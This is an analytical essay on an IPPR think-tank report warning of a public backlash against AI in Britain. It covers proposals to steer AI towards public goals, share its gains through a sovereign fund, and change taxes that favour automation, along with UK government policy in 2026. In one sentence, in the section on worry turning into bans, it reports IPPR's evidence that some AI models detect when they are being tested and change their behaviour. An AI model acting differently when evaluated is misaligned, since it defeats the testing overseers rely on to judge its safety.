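# IPPR's warning of an AI "techlash" in Britain and its case for sharing the gains

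## The report and the policy it criticised

On 16 April 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-of-centre think tank in London, published *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a short report on how European governments should handle artificial intelligence. Roa Powell, a senior research fellow, and Carsten Jung, IPPR's interim associate director for economic policy and AI, wrote the report. Powell and Jung (2026) argued that governments had put great effort into growing the AI industry and speeding up the use of AI, which they called AI acceleration, but had given far less thought to what the technology was for. The public was already worried, and Powell and Jung expected this worry to harden into opposition to AI of any kind, with calls for outright bans or a halt to new data centres, if politicians could not point to benefits that most people felt. They proposed instead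 that governments steer AI towards chosen public benefits, an approach they named "AI directionism".

Powell and Jung wrote for European governments in general, but IPPR addressed the accompanying press release to the UK government. In it, IPPR (2026) warned that the government risked a "techlash" unless it showed who benefits from AI. It asked ministers to return windfall gains (unusually large profits or rises in value) from the state's AI investments to the public, and to send AI engineers into schools, hospitals and local councils to find out where the technology helps. It also called for taxes and subsidies that favour firms using AI to make workers more productive (augmentation) over firms using it to replace them (automation), and for regulators to enforce competition law harder so that a handful of companies do not end up controlling the AI economy.

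IPPR put the request about windfalls first in the release, though Powell and Jung argue for it in only three paragraphs near the end of their report. IPPR also made a stronger claim about jobs in the release, telling journalists to expect significant disruption to the labour market within twelve months. In the report, Powell and Jung wrote that effects on jobs were beginning to show and that economists' predictions varied wildly. In the trade press, Public Sector Executive's *Report warns that government risks ai backlash without sharing benefits* and Quinn's *UK Gov Risks ‘Techlash’ Unless It Spreads AI’s Benefits* follow the release closely and repeat the twelve-month forecast.

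The word "techlash", a blend of "technology" and "backlash", is older than the current argument about AI. In *Word of the Year 2018* (2018), Oxford Languages traced it to a headline in *The Economist* in November 2013 and defined it as a strong and widespread reaction against the growing power of large technology companies, particularly those of Silicon Valley. Oxford Languages shortlisted it for word of the year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which political campaigns had used personal data harvested from millions of people.

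Adrian Wooldridge, who wrote the 2013 article, predicted that the technology elite would join bankers and oilmen "in public demonology", a line that Salon (2013) quoted at the time. In an interview for IT Business Edge's *Expect a Public Backlash Against the Uber-Rich Tech Elite*, he said this had not happened sooner because people could see what they got from an iPad but not what they got from a banker. Powell and Jung reason similarly about AI, writing that there will always be risks and that people will accept them only if they can see what AI is for.

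Powell and Jung use "techlash" more broadly than Wooldridge, to cover hostility to the technology as well as to the companies and their owners. They list several early signs: local opposition to data centres, the copyright dispute with writers and artists, fears for children's safety, protests about extreme risks, and a consumer boycott called QuitGPT. The groups involved want different things and have not joined forces, but Powell and Jung think a serious AI accident or a visible shock to jobs could quickly unite them.

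### IPPR and Labour

IPPR dates from 1988. Its founders meant it as a counterweight to the free-market think tanks of the Thatcher years, according to *Harry Quilter-Pinner*, a *New Statesman* profile of its current director (Cunliffe, 2025). IPPR is a charity with no party affiliation. Quilter-Pinner told Cunliffe that it works with all parties, and gave the example of the Liberal Democrats, who took up its proposal for free personal care.

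IPPR's staff have tended to go on to Labour politics. Its alumni include David Miliband and Patricia Hewitt, both ministers in the last Labour government, and a good number of the Labour MPs first elected in 2024. Within a fortnight of Labour's return to power that July, IPPR (2024) announced that its executive director, Carys Roberts, and an associate director, Rachel Statham, were leaving to join the prime minister's policy unit. Liz Kendall, who ran AI policy as technology secretary when the report came out, says on her website that she was once an associate director of IPPR in charge of health and social care. IPPR claims some of the government's main policies as its own ideas, including the change in the fiscal rules and the state energy company GB Energy.

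Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Schumacher, *UK*, 2026). The connection with IPPR continued under Burnham. *Who's Who In Andy Burnham's No 10?* (Rodgers, 2026) lists James Purnell, a former chair of IPPR, as chief of staff and Graeme Cooke, another IPPR alumnus, as head of the policy unit. Matthew McGregor left IPPR's board of trustees to become director of political strategy.

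The April 2026 warning came from people whom ministers knew well and whose ideas they had used before, which probably got it a hearing. Those ties are also a reason to read the report as advice on how a centre-left government might keep its AI programme going, since Powell and Jung say they want AI to spread.

### From safety to acceleration

Britain's first major policies on advanced AI focused on its dangers. In April 2023 the Conservative government set up a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. That November it held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models.

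Labour at first promised to go further. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for legislation, ministers said they would seek a suitable law to bind the developers of the most powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing noted in *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) that there were few details and that nobody expected a law as comprehensive as the European Union's AI Act.

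Policy shifted in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Matt Clifford wrote its 50 recommendations and the government committed to acting on all of them, according to the OECD's policy database. Starmer promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy, a phrase quoted in City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026). The plan was to build computing capacity, open up public data, spread AI through public services and business, and support British AI companies.

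Much of the rest followed within six months. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and opened bidding for AI growth zones, where data centres get easier planning permission and better access to power. In June they dropped the promised AI bill from that parliamentary session. In July they published a roadmap for compute (processing power), backed by £2 billion, and switched on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. The bill was still absent from the next legislative programme, in May 2026, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026).

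By January 2026 ministers counted 38 of the 50 actions as done. The progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) credits the growth zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. There were five of them by then, in Oxfordshire, North East England, Lanarkshire, and north and south Wales. An accompanying sheet of figures, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026), puts national AI computing capacity at 21 exaflops in 2025, up from 2 the year before, with a target of 420 by 2030. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.)

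Powell and Jung set these events out on a timeline, with a second line for the EU, where the story is similar. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and by November 2025 the European Commission had proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify it and other digital rules. Powell and Jung colour each event by whether it served safety, acceleration or direction. From 2025 on, acceleration dominates, and direction is mostly an afterthought.

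This describes fairly accurately where the effort went. Ministers shelved the law and found billions for computing, but they also continued safety work. The AI Security Institute got £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and by January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models. British safety policy after 2024 came to rely on testing by a public body, with no new legal duties on the companies.

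The charge that policy had no direction is harder to settle, partly because IPPR had earlier been more favourable. Jung welcomed the Action Plan when it came out, in IPPR's *Government’s AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025). He said that AI could bring either eight million job losses with no gain in output, or no job losses and gains of up to £306 billion a year, and that the government had understood the need to steer towards the second. Fifteen months later, he and Powell argued that it was not steering strongly enough. They concede that the Action Plan has some directional elements and that Britain is ahead of many countries in trying AI out in public services. But they write that ministers measure success by investment and the growth of the AI sector, and that many of the projects held up as proof of public benefit are small, such as help with planning decisions or a tool that converts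 text to British spelling.

Ministers could cite bigger examples than the ones Powell and Jung chose, which understate the government's work. By the government's own count, AI now assists with a third of the chest X-rays taken in the National Health Service, about 2.4 million scans. Ministers had also announced trials of AI tutoring tools that might reach 450,000 poorer pupils, and had set up a unit to study how AI affects work. Powell and Jung have a stronger case when they say that nobody in government had tried to give the public a share in the financial gains from AI, but events made that part of their press release out of date.

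### A fund that already existed

On the evening of 16 April, the day of IPPR's warning, Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Fund at Wayve, a British self-driving car company. The fund, also known as the Sovereign AI Unit, has £500 million of public money to support British AI companies. In its announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the UK government's technology department compared it to a venture capital fund "with the muscle of the state behind it".

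A venture fund buys equity stakes, or part-ownership, in young companies that are usually too new and too risky for a bank to lend to. If a fund pays £5 million for a tenth of a start-up that later sells for £500 million, its stake is worth £50 million, or somewhat less in practice because later investors dilute earlier ones. If the company fails, the fund loses its £5 million. If the state had given the same £5 million as a grant, it would have had no claim on the sale. Governments have traditionally supported new technology with grants, and Horton (2026), in *UK launches £500m ‘Sovereign AI’ fund to scale homegrown tech champions*, reports that ministers presented the new fund as a decisive move beyond them.

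A public wealth fund is a broader idea. The state owns a pool of assets and saves, spends or pays out the returns for the public. A fund owned by a national government is usually called a sovereign wealth fund. The state can use the returns to pay a citizens' dividend, which is a regular payment to individuals, but it doesn't have to. A state can also own a venture fund whose only purpose is to help companies grow, and the Sovereign AI Fund was a fund of this kind when Kendall launched it.

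The unit had existed for about a year when IPPR published its release. It had already put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery, and in January the government had announced that the next phase would start in April, with up to £500 million and the venture investor James Wise as chair. The release includes the line that the think tank "calls for sovereign AI fund to share economic gains with the public", so anyone who saw it beside the evening's news might have supposed that IPPR had asked for a fund and got one within hours. Powell and Jung, however, mention the British fund by name and treat it as a starting point.

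The state had accepted that it should own stakes in AI companies. IPPR proposed going "one step further" and passing some of the returns on to citizens.

Ministers expected the public to gain by another route. In her speech in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) spoke of greater control over a vital technology and greater benefits from it for everyone in the country. Her department promised skilled jobs, less reliance on foreign technology giants, and economic rewards that stay in Britain. In a note for editors, officials wrote that some of the start-ups given free time on public supercomputers had granted the fund a right of first refusal, meaning the option to invest when they next raise money. They described this as a way for the public to capture value from national resources, which was the closest the announcement came to IPPR's idea. That value would go to the fund,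 however, and officials did not explain how any of it might reach households.

Powell and Jung do not go into much detail either. They suggest channelling returns into "dividends and transition support for citizens most exposed to displacement", which could mean a payment to everyone plus help for people who lose their jobs to AI, or money only for those who lose their jobs.

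## IPPR's case for directing AI and sharing its gains

Jung used the word "directionism" a year before the April 2026 report. Jung and Desikan (2025), in *The direction of AI innovation in the UK*, compared it with two other kinds of policy. Governments that want to accelerate AI supply capital, computing power and skilled people. Governments worried about safety write rules on privacy and bias, and test models. A government that wanted to direct AI would pick particular problems, such as childhood obesity or poor rural transport, and use grants, public contracts and access to public infrastructure to reward companies for working on them.

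Powell and Jung kept that idea and gave it a political purpose, as a way to head off the techlash.

### From worry to bans

IPPR argues that worry about AI is rising and that people meet its risks well before they feel its benefits. It says worry about particular harms then turns into opposition to AI as a whole, and the pressure for bans and data-centre moratoriums crowds out careful policy. In its view, giving people visible benefits and a share of the gains would keep some room for careful policy.

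The evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on. Powell and Jung support the claim of rising concern with surveys from Britain, the United States and elsewhere. They support the claim that risks arrive first with evidence that companies have blamed AI for layoffs and that some models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. They rely on Jung's own study of AI companies to show that the benefits are slow to arrive, but it offers little support for this because it covers what companies sell, not what their customers gain.

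IPPR's evidence that opinion is hardening comes from the US. IPPR cites Blue Rose Research, a US polling firm, on a growing group of Americans who oppose AI in principle, then writes that Europe is "far from immune". The European disputes it lists are about copyright, children's safety and local building. These are specific grievances that might harden into general opposition or might be settled one at a time. IPPR gives no example of a European government that has adopted a moratorium or a ban, or come close to doing so.

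The last step matters most for policy but has the least evidence. Powell and Jung cite no study in which visible benefits, or a share of the profits, made people more tolerant of AI. Whether they are right probably depends on what people object to. Someone who thinks AI has brought too little in return for its risks might change their mind after seeing it work in a hospital. But better cancer scans don't address the concerns of a parent worried about chatbots, or a novelist whose books were used to train AI.

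IPPR cites evidence that people would rather policy kept them in work than replaced their lost income. If so, its proposals on jobs should do more to calm public opinion than the payout it put at the top of its press release.

### Four kinds of intervention

Most of the detailed proposals are about steering AI towards problems that companies neglect because solving them makes little money. Powell and Jung want government to place software engineers inside schools, hospitals and councils, as the big AI companies already do with their corporate customers. The companies call these staff forward-deployed engineers. An engineer might join a hospital team, look for a task where AI would help, build a tool, adjust it as the staff use it, and report back to a central team that decides what to expand. A central "constitution" would tie the engineers' work to agreed public goals, and the public would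 debate the tools before a large roll-out.

The arrangement lets people who know the work choose which problems to tackle. Powell and Jung see a mismatch in health, where technology executives promise cures for most diseases and start-ups work on diagnosis and treatment, but practitioners mainly want better community care.

IPPR would also change how the state buys AI. Public bodies tend to buy it off the shelf, as hardware or software licences. Under outcomes-based procurement, a health authority would pay for fewer hospital admissions, or a school system for better teacher retention, and the supplier would work out how to achieve that. A central unit would pool demand from across government to offer companies a market large enough to justify the investment. The contracts would be difficult to write because outcomes also change for other reasons. Hospital admissions fall in a mild winter,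 for example, so someone would have to work out how much of the drop was due to the supplier.

The third steering tool is regulation that creates a market. Britain's zero-emission vehicle mandate requires a rising share of each carmaker's new sales to be zero-emission. Powell and Jung suggest a similar rule requiring a rising share of data centres to use AI to move their electricity demand away from peak hours. They also propose compulsory independent audits of high-risk AI products, which would create customers for European auditing firms.

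The data-centre rule is modelled on the car mandate, which sets a result and lets manufacturers decide how to achieve it, but it differs in prescribing a method, since data centres must use AI to spread their load. A rule requiring them to spread their load by any means would relieve the grid just as well.

Preparing sectors for AI includes setting clear standards, which Powell and Jung treat as a way to speed up adoption as well as make it safer. A hospital that doesn't know who is liable when an AI tool makes a mistake has a good reason not to buy one. Journalists have no agreed rules on when to tell readers they used AI, and health apps sold for "wellbeing" face few standards. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, leave no standard record for investigators to follow if something goes wrong. Some gaps exist independently of AI, but adding AI to a health service that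 already fails to reach poorer areas will widen the difference.

Powell and Jung begin their discussion of market power with the AI supply chain, where Nvidia has about 80% of the market for AI chips and three companies dominate cloud computing. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 already allows Britain's competition regulator to impose rules of conduct on entrenched firms before they do harm, but Powell and Jung think ministers have lost the will to use the Act. They note that the government told the regulator to favour investment and that a former Amazon executive now chairs the regulator.

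They also want public support for open-source AI models, which anyone can freely use and modify, and for small models that run on local devices. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) share the worry and warn that Labour's approach could strengthen technology monopolies. Powell and Jung cite this work in arguing that Europe should back a range of options, and often wait to see which innovations are profitable before copying them cheaply. A country that does this adopts models designed by others, so most of its influence would have to come from how it uses them.

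Powell and Jung would distribute the gains by changing taxes and subsidies to favour using AI to augment workers, giving workers a say in how employers introduce AI, and helping people move into work less exposed to automation, such as care and mental health. They would also give the public a stake in AI companies through a sovereign fund. They want to protect employment partly because people have more bargaining power when the economy still needs their work than when they live on a payment from the state.

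### What 3,000 AI companies sell

As part of their case that markets will not steer AI by themselves, Powell and Jung write that 85% of AI applications target general process improvements and 15% target specific problems in specific sectors. The figures come from the 2025 study by Jung and Desikan, who built a database of AI organisations with offices in Britain.

Jung and Desikan began with a public directory, WAIfinder, and added 63 companies, including Palantir and IBM. They used a language model connected to web search to gather information on each organisation and sort it into categories. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to place each one on a grid according to whether it offers a general capability or a solution to a narrowly defined problem, and whether it sells to many sectors or one. Using AI to detect damp in homes would count as highly specific, while improving business processes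 with AI analytics for any customer would count as highly general. They put the database at 3,256 firms in their summary, and write in the appendix that they analysed 3,150 that were still in business.

About 70% of the companies in the database worked in the knowledge economy, which includes finance, professional services and health. Of 200 applications specialised in health, 48 aimed to improve diagnosis, 24 aimed to prevent illness, and none tried to coordinate health services across a community. Only 9% of transport companies worked on what Jung and Desikan regard as the public's main needs, such as linking different kinds of public transport.

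Jung and Desikan checked the sources and summaries for 50 companies and found them accurate. They don't report a similar check on how GPT-4 sorted the companies, and they call their findings "indicative and experimental".

This kind of classification can show what British AI companies say they are selling, but not how much AI does for the public. Each company counts once, so a start-up with three staff counts as much as Google Health. The 85% is a share of firms, though Powell and Jung described it as a share of applications a year later. It is also unclear how much of the sector the classification covers. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counted 5,862 AI firms, but it may have defined them differently.

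The bigger omission, which Jung and Desikan acknowledge, is the use of general-purpose AI inside ordinary businesses. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026) surveyed nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms for *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* and found that over half used AI. Most relied on widely available tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and only about one in ten had a system built for its own operations. So a large part of AI's effect, good or bad, comes through products that the database was not designed to cover.

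Whether a product is "general" is also a poor guide to its public value. A general transcription tool might save a social worker an hour a day, while a very specific product might help a casino keep its customers playing. Jung and Desikan concede part of this, noting that factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, but a great deal once they had redesigned the whole building around the work. IPPR dropped that caution in its press release, *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms* (2025), which announced that the industry "lacks purpose".

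The health figures are more useful, though they don't prove that 12% is too small a share for prevention, because nobody knows what the right share would be. The community health coordination category is empty, perhaps because no public body buys such services, and outcomes-based procurement could change that. A survey by the consultancy Technopolis Group offers some support for this explanation, since British businesses named the lack of an identified need among the main barriers to adopting AI.

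### Taxing people and taxing software

Powell and Jung argue that tax breaks on software have given firms a reason to automate work they might otherwise have augmented. How true this is in Britain depends on which taxes one considers.

Suppose a company can get a piece of work done either by employing someone for a year at £40,000 or by spending £40,000 on computers and software. Employers pay national insurance, a payroll tax, at 15%, according to the Tax Foundation, a US think tank. This example ignores the first slice of pay, on which employers owe nothing. The main rate of corporation tax, which is charged on profits, is 25%.

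| | Employee | Computers and software |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or price | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Employer national insurance | £6,000 | £0 |
| Cost before corporation tax | £46,000 | £40,000 |
| Corporation tax saved | £11,500 | £10,000 |
| Final cost | £34,500 | £30,000 |

The person costs the company £4,500 more than the machine, entirely because of national insurance. The company can deduct wages from its taxable profits in the year it pays them. It can also deduct the entire cost of qualifying equipment in the first year under "full expensing", which the government has kept, according to Saffery's *Autumn Budget 2025 for businesses*. If it had to write the equipment off at the standard 14% a year instead, it would save only £1,400 in tax in the first year, with the other £8,600 in savings spread over later years.

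The relief makes automation cheaper, but it does so by treating equipment as the tax system already treats wages, so it doesn't by itself favour machines over workers. A firm that rents its AI by the month normally deducts the bill as a running cost and needs no special relief. In Britain, the payroll tax looks like a better target than the software breaks that Powell and Jung emphasise.

The comparison looks starker when the worker's own taxes are included. *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI*, by the Labour-supporting group Progress, compares an average "tax wedge" of 31.4% on employing a person with 20% VAT on a subscription to an AI agent. Most businesses can reclaim that VAT, so for them the gap is wider than Progress suggests. But the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, found that Britain's wedge on an average full-time earner was the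 lowest in the G7 in 2024, before employers' national insurance went up.

A government could narrow the gap by cutting employers' national insurance, but it would have to find the money elsewhere. The employment law firm Lewis Silkin argues in its commentary *AI and NICs* (2026) that ministers have other ways to raise revenue. Restricting tax reliefs on equipment would raise money but could discourage investment of every kind. The Tony Blair Institute's *A pro-growth roadmap for business tax reform* proposes the opposite, letting companies deduct the full cost of capital investment immediately. The institute estimates that this, together with a new tax on commercial landowners to replace business rates, would add 0.75% to GDP.

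Powell and Jung draw closely on the International Monetary Fund for their tax proposals. In *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024), IMF staff recommend that governments reconsider corporate tax breaks that inefficiently favour the rapid displacement of jobs. They reject a special tax on AI as "not advisable" because it could slow investment and would be hard to run. They prefer stronger taxes on income from capital, including capital gains and perhaps excess profits, and more generous unemployment insurance. Powell and Jung propose reconsidering the tax breaks first and strengthening capital taxes later.

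These two measures would have different effects. *The AI Layoff Trap (2026)* sets out a model in which each firm automates too much because it ignores the sales other firms lose when laid-off workers spend less. If a firm's profit is π and the state taxes profit at a rate t, the firm keeps (1 − t)π. The level of automation that maximises π also maximises (1 − t)π, so the tax doesn't change how much the firm automates. If automating a task adds £10,000 to profit, a 25% tax leaves £7,500, and the firm still automates. A levy of £12,000 on each automated task would turn that gain into a loss, so the firm would not automate it.

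In the same model, unconditional payments to households also leave the incentive to automate unchanged. By this reasoning, a citizens' dividend could compensate people for automation but wouldn't reduce it, so IPPR would need another policy to keep people in work.

Economists disagree about whether governments should try to reduce it at all. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile only once office and professional workers start to consider moving into manual jobs, which could happen soon. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, includes sceptics who think such taxes are hard to define, administer and justify. For example, a company might buy a coding assistant to help its programmers this year and hire half as many next year, and a tax inspector could not tell from the invoice which use the company intended.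 Cutting payroll tax avoids that problem because nobody has to decide which software helps workers and which replaces them.

Michel (2026), an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, arguing that taxing AI would hurt the workers the tax is meant to help. History gives this view some support. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that machines took over nearly all farm work, which once employed most Americans, yet real income per worker is now about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century and labour still receives around two-thirds of national income. This is reassuring about the long run, but Powell and Jung are worried about the next few years, and an average over two centuries shows little about how a translator who loses their job will fare in that time.

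### Pro-worker AI

Three MIT economists, two of them Nobel laureates, make the most developed case for changing the kind of AI that companies build. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. A technology can make workers faster at their existing tasks, make machines better at theirs, move tasks from people to machines, let less expert people do work that once needed an expert, or create new tasks for people. The economists regard only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good for workers.

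They illustrate the difference with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through every step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job. The other uses a trained mechanic's photographs and test data to suggest what to check next, and fills in the paperwork. An airline might buy either one to keep its planes flying, but the first makes the mechanic's training worthless, while the second gives the mechanic more to apply it to.

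Acemoglu and colleagues believe companies will build too few tools of the second kind. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on what they know. Managers can shift that extra pay to shareholders by making those workers replaceable, and may do so even when the new technology lowers total output. Software developers then build what managers want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the field's fixation on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that outdo people at all mental work. Their nine remedies include equal tax treatment of hiring and equipment, stricter competition policy and a voice for workers, and Powell and Jung repeat all three.

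The economist Joshua Gans, who found the paper annoying, objects in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that expertise is valuable largely because it is scarce. If AI gives more people the capabilities of an expert, it expands what workers can do but lowers the price of the expertise, so the definition leads to conflicting conclusions. By the same logic, it is doubtful that teaching everyone to read was good for workers, because it was bad for scribes. He adds that nobody can reliably predict which tools will raise the demand for labour, and that the nine policies have no clear connection to a market failure.

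The first objection is strong, and it makes "pro-worker" hard to use as a test for subsidies. His last objection is less fair, because when a firm lowers total output to shift income from staff to shareholders, that is a market failure by any ordinary standard. But an official could accept this and still not know which of two AI products to support.

These ideas are also hard to borrow for the IPPR programme because they assume slower progress in AI. Acemoglu and colleagues expect collaboration to be worthwhile because they think AGI is distant and most expert work will need people for a long time. Powell and Jung write that even cautious forecasts of human-level AI have become startlingly short. If human-level AI does arrive soon, the case for subsidising augmentation weakens, because the state could end up paying firms to keep people in work that machines could do alone. The case for a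 public stake in the profits would get stronger. Powell and Jung's package covers both possibilities, but they don't say how the balance between subsidies and a public stake should shift as AI improves.

### Whether the state can steer

Free-market critics doubt that officials know enough to direct a technology. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) points to cash machines, which people expected to replace bank tellers. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved the tellers into customer service. Similarly, spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis. An official who had tried to protect tellers or bookkeepers might have prevented both changes.

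The embedded engineers would partly address this, because they would learn from nurses and teachers what is worth building before anyone in Whitehall chose what to back. They would help less in the wider economy, where the government neither runs the organisations nor buys the products.

Acemoglu and colleagues would start with health and education because the state pays for so much of both. Government programmes cover 43% of American health spending, and the state's share in Britain is far higher. As an example of successful steering, they cite a 2009 law under which the US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. The share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. The result is impressive, but officials were spreading an existing product and counting the hospitals that had it, which is closer to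 accelerating technology than to directing it. IPPR is asking for products that often don't exist yet, and for payment by results.

Britain's record is mixed, and some of the harshest evidence comes from Jung himself. Jung and Desikan found that ministers were not making meaningful use of the "mission boards" that Labour had set up to coordinate departments around its main goals. Innovate UK, the agency that funds business innovation, had no full account of how its grants related to the government's wider aims. They also quote the economists Diane Coyle and Adam Muhtar on British industrial policy's "failure to learn or to build on successes". But they cite evaluations from several countries showing that grants aimed at particular technologies or problems led to more radical innovations, while broad schemes for small firms did more to spread existing ones. Britain's tax credit for research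 has also raised business innovation, though it does not steer firms towards particular technologies or problems.

Buying outcomes would put more strain on the civil service. Powell and Jung acknowledge that its capacity to do this with new technology is "highly limited", citing a 2025 report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

Powell and Jung base their hopes on three government schemes. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence is an in-house team of engineers who build tools for public services. The AI Exemplars programme tests a small set of applications in areas such as health, education and justice, though Powell and Jung say many of these only improve routine operations. The Ministry of Justice announced its first forward-deployed engineers in November 2025, and five months later Powell and Jung called the trial a model that others could copy. For all three schemes,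 they cite government announcements and programme pages but no evaluation of results. These sources are enough to justify trying the schemes on a larger scale, but not to show that they work.

Powell and Jung respond to the doubts about state capacity. Governments would need better coordination between departments, more technical staff, and the habit of learning by doing, and they argue that the rich democracies already have the beginnings of all three. Citing the OECD, they say that missions can run through small dedicated teams, without a single grand plan or central control. They think France is somewhat ahead, because its France 2030 investment programme sets concrete goals and leaves delivery to many specialised bodies. They write that Britain can manage such policy in "a narrowly focussed and disciplined way", starting from the AI Exemplars and moving gradually to harder problems.

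This reply is sensible but slow. Jung and Desikan had also advised starting where the goals are clearest, as in health, and running prototypes first in other areas. Yet Powell and Jung insist that governments must change course in 2026, before the backlash deepens. A government that learns by doing in a few hospitals and courts could take years to produce anything most voters would notice.

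## What the Starmer and Burnham governments have done

Keir Starmer's ministers argued that growing the AI industry was itself the way to benefit the public. Seven weeks after IPPR's report came out, Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, described a Unilever soap factory in Warrington that had closed after more than 130 years. Developers were turning it into an AI data centre, which he said would bring investment and skilled jobs to a town where many people had felt left behind.

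He said Britain had three options. It could ignore AI and hope for the best, or remove the guardrails and accept that some places would fall behind while wealth and power became concentrated in fewer hands. He preferred a "third path", in which technology companies start, grow and stay in Britain and communities across the country feel the rewards. The state would support risk-takers, make some bets of its own and give workers security through the change.

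Starmer shared much of IPPR's diagnosis but differed on how the rewards of a company's success would reach everyone else. In his account they would arrive as jobs and local investment, so the government's main task was to help British companies succeed, with simpler regulation, money from pension funds and public contracts. Powell and Jung wanted the state to do something more once the companies had succeeded.

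When Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April, she promised control over a vital technology as well as wider benefits. Control was also her main argument for the AI Hardware Plan, a £1.1 billion package she announced on the day of Starmer's speech. *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026) quotes her as saying that countries that control the hardware "will hold the keys to the future". The plan includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, which ministers want running by 2030, and £400 million for advanced chips. The state would be an early customer, spending £150 million that summer on inference chips, which run trained AI models. *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports a separate fund to train businesses in AI and help them adopt it.

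According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the Treasury has since cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Compounded over ten years, that would leave productivity 4% to 14% higher than otherwise. If wages kept pace, which IPPR doubts, someone on £40,000 would be roughly £1,600 to £5,500 a year better off, far more than most people would expect from a citizens' dividend.

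Starmer mostly took it for granted that the companies should be British. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, explained why in a lecture on 30 November. In *A modern Britain*, published in IPPR's own journal, Jones (2026) considers what happens if AI agents take over work that people now do and British employers rent those agents from American companies. The state would lose the tax on wages and pay out more in benefits, while another country would tax the AI company's profits. Jones cited estimates from the Windfall Trust that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers, at a cost of up to £50 billion in lost tax and £20 billion in extra welfare spending. If the upper figures all belong to the same scenario, that is £10,000 for each worker affected.

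A British AI company would at least pay its corporation tax in Britain. But the state would still lose the tax on wages, and most of the profit would go to shareholders. So Jones's reasoning supports both Starmer's plan to build British companies and IPPR's view that building them is not enough.

### Burnham breaks up the technology department

Andy Burnham came to office with other priorities, chiefly the cost of living, devolution and social care. Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* that Kendall left the government on his first day, 20 July. Burnham then abolished the three-year-old department she had run. He also cancelled Starmer's digital identity scheme and said the money would help pay for a tax cut on electricity bills.

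Burnham split AI policy three ways, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). An enlarged business department took over AI adoption and emerging technologies. The culture department got the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, the in-house team of engineers that Powell and Jung admire. The AI Security Institute and a task force to support Burnham went to a new office serving the prime minister and the Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, until then the junior minister for AI, gained the right to attend Cabinet, but Ball found it unclear how much of this work he would oversee.

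Ministers said they wanted to spread technology policy across government because technology is not a separate sector of the economy. Powell and Jung might partly agree, since they want AI engineers inside schools and hospitals, but their plan also relies on a strong central team. The incubator would be an obvious home for that team, but it now sits in a department that Ball calls a "minnow" with little political clout. The Government Digital Service, which moved many public services online after 2011, went to the same department. The service's early success had depended on the Cabinet Office's power to make reluctant ministries cooperate.

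Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, said the old department's problems included low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, predicted in Ball's article that big plans for digital public services would now recede while the business secretary looked for foreign investment. She thought this might not be unwelcome after six breathless years.

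### A competition for public contracts

On 31 August the new chancellor, John Healey, opened the first competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy research and development from British AI companies. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes four of them. Although the title refers to public services, only one competition concerns a service that most people use. It asks for AI that automates work in the National Health Service, coordinates care and supports decisions. The others are about connecting data and AI across defence systems, making AI computing more efficient, and testing the security of AI agents.

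The health competition is still a test of IPPR's ideas. In Jung and Desikan's database, the category for coordinating community health services was empty. If companies had neglected this work because no public body was buying, some should now come forward. The test would be clearer if the competition were limited to community care, because a company could also respond with a tool for coordinating care inside a hospital.

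As in the outcomes-based procurement that Powell and Jung propose, officials in Healey's scheme describe a problem and companies suggest how to solve it. Outcomes-based procurement pays for results, but Healey's scheme offers upfront payments where appropriate, because small companies often lose public contracts for lack of cash reserves or a track record.

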